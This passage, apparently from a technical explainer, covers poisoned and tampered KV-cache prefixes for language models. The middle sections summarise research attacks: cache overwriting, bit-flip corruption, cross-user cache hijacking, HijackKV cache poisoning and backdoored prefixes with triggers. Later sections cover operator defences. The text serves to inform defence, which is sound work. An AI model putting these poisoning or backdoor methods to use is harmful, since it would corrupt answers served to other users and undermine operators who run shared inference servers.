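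None of these flaws is a backdoor of the kind a poisoned prefix creates. The 2025 flaw needed a malformed file and harmed the server regardless of what the model had learned, and a software update can fix it. A poisoned prefix is a valid file with the right dimensions and ordinary numbers, so it would load correctly on a fully updated server, and the harm would appear only in the model's answers. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* record listed no known exploitation as of 24 November 2025, but that covers only the software flaw, not the use of poisoned prefixes.

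### Tampering with a cache in memory

An attacker may not need to supply a file, because changing the keys and values in a running server can have a similar effect. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, overwrote part of a model's cache with one computed from a text on another topic. Across 324 settings on Qwen 3 models, the model changed the subject only when they overwrote every layer. Even then, it sometimes partly returned to the original topic.

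Smaller changes can also matter. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) reviews CacheTrap, an attack that flips a single bit in one request's cached values, which its developers confirmed with a physical bit flip on a graphics card. The paper itself studies bit flips in a cache block that many requests share. Most of these flips changed the output without making it obviously broken, and the damage persisted for the requests that used the block. *BlockJack* (2026) alters the table that maps each request to its cache block, without changing the cached values, so one user's request can read another user's context.

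These attacks require access to the server's memory or a way to cause hardware faults. *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires neither. Most servers reuse a cached passage only if everything before it is also identical, but some newer systems save more computation by reusing it wherever the same passage appears. A passage's keys and values also depend on the text before it. If an attacker submits their own text followed by a company's list of frequently asked questions, the attacker's text affects the keys and values cached for that list. The server may then reuse them when another user's request contains the same list, even if that request contains nothing malicious.

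A single attempt at the attack succeeded 94% of the time on average. The attack still worked when the server recomputed up to half of the reused vectors, which such systems do to improve accuracy. The cached list behaves much like a poisoned prefix, except that the server computes the vectors from text instead of training them. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) describes a related effect, in which a model's written reasoning continues to influence it through the cache after the system has discarded the text.

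None of these papers tests a trained prefix, but a Cartridge that many users share would occupy the same kind of memory. Tampering might therefore affect it too.

### What operators can do, and what they would miss

None of the studies of poisoned prefixes reports finding one outside an experiment. That is only weak evidence that none exist, because few people share prefixes and no published detector can check them for backdoors.

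Training prefixes in-house avoids the risk of downloading a poisoned file, and for most operators it is the most useful precaution. It takes modest compute. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a good Cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model in about 30 minutes on eight H100 graphics cards, and a prefix for a simple classification task should need much less. But the operator may still train on planted text, and a backdoor in the base model can survive because the model's weights stay frozen. Hardalov and colleagues used a second, larger model to write the training questions, and an operator who does the same has to trust that model as well.

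Operators should also record each prefix's exact base model, the version of its training data, and who ran the training. If someone later discovers planted text in a document collection, an operator with hundreds of Cartridges can look up which ones to delete and retrain. The record doesn't reveal a backdoor, and a dishonest supplier can falsify it.

A digital signature confirms that a file was signed by the holder of a particular secret key and hasn't changed since. Checking it would reveal if an attacker had swapped a trusted prefix for a poisoned one on a download site or on the operator's own disk. Like a checksum, it wouldn't reveal poison already present when the publisher signed the file. It also can't protect the vectors once the server has loaded them into memory, and it doesn't apply to HijackKV, which involves no prefix file.

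Operators should test the prefix on the base model that will run it. Ordinary requests can reveal a poorly hidden backdoor, such as the one that put the tumour text into about one in 22 summaries of ordinary bills. Laguna and colleagues' results are a good reason to include requests unrelated to the prefix's task. Operators can also try known triggers such as "cf" with little effort. But a prefix will pass any number of tests if its backdoor stays dormant on clean text and none of the tests include its trigger.
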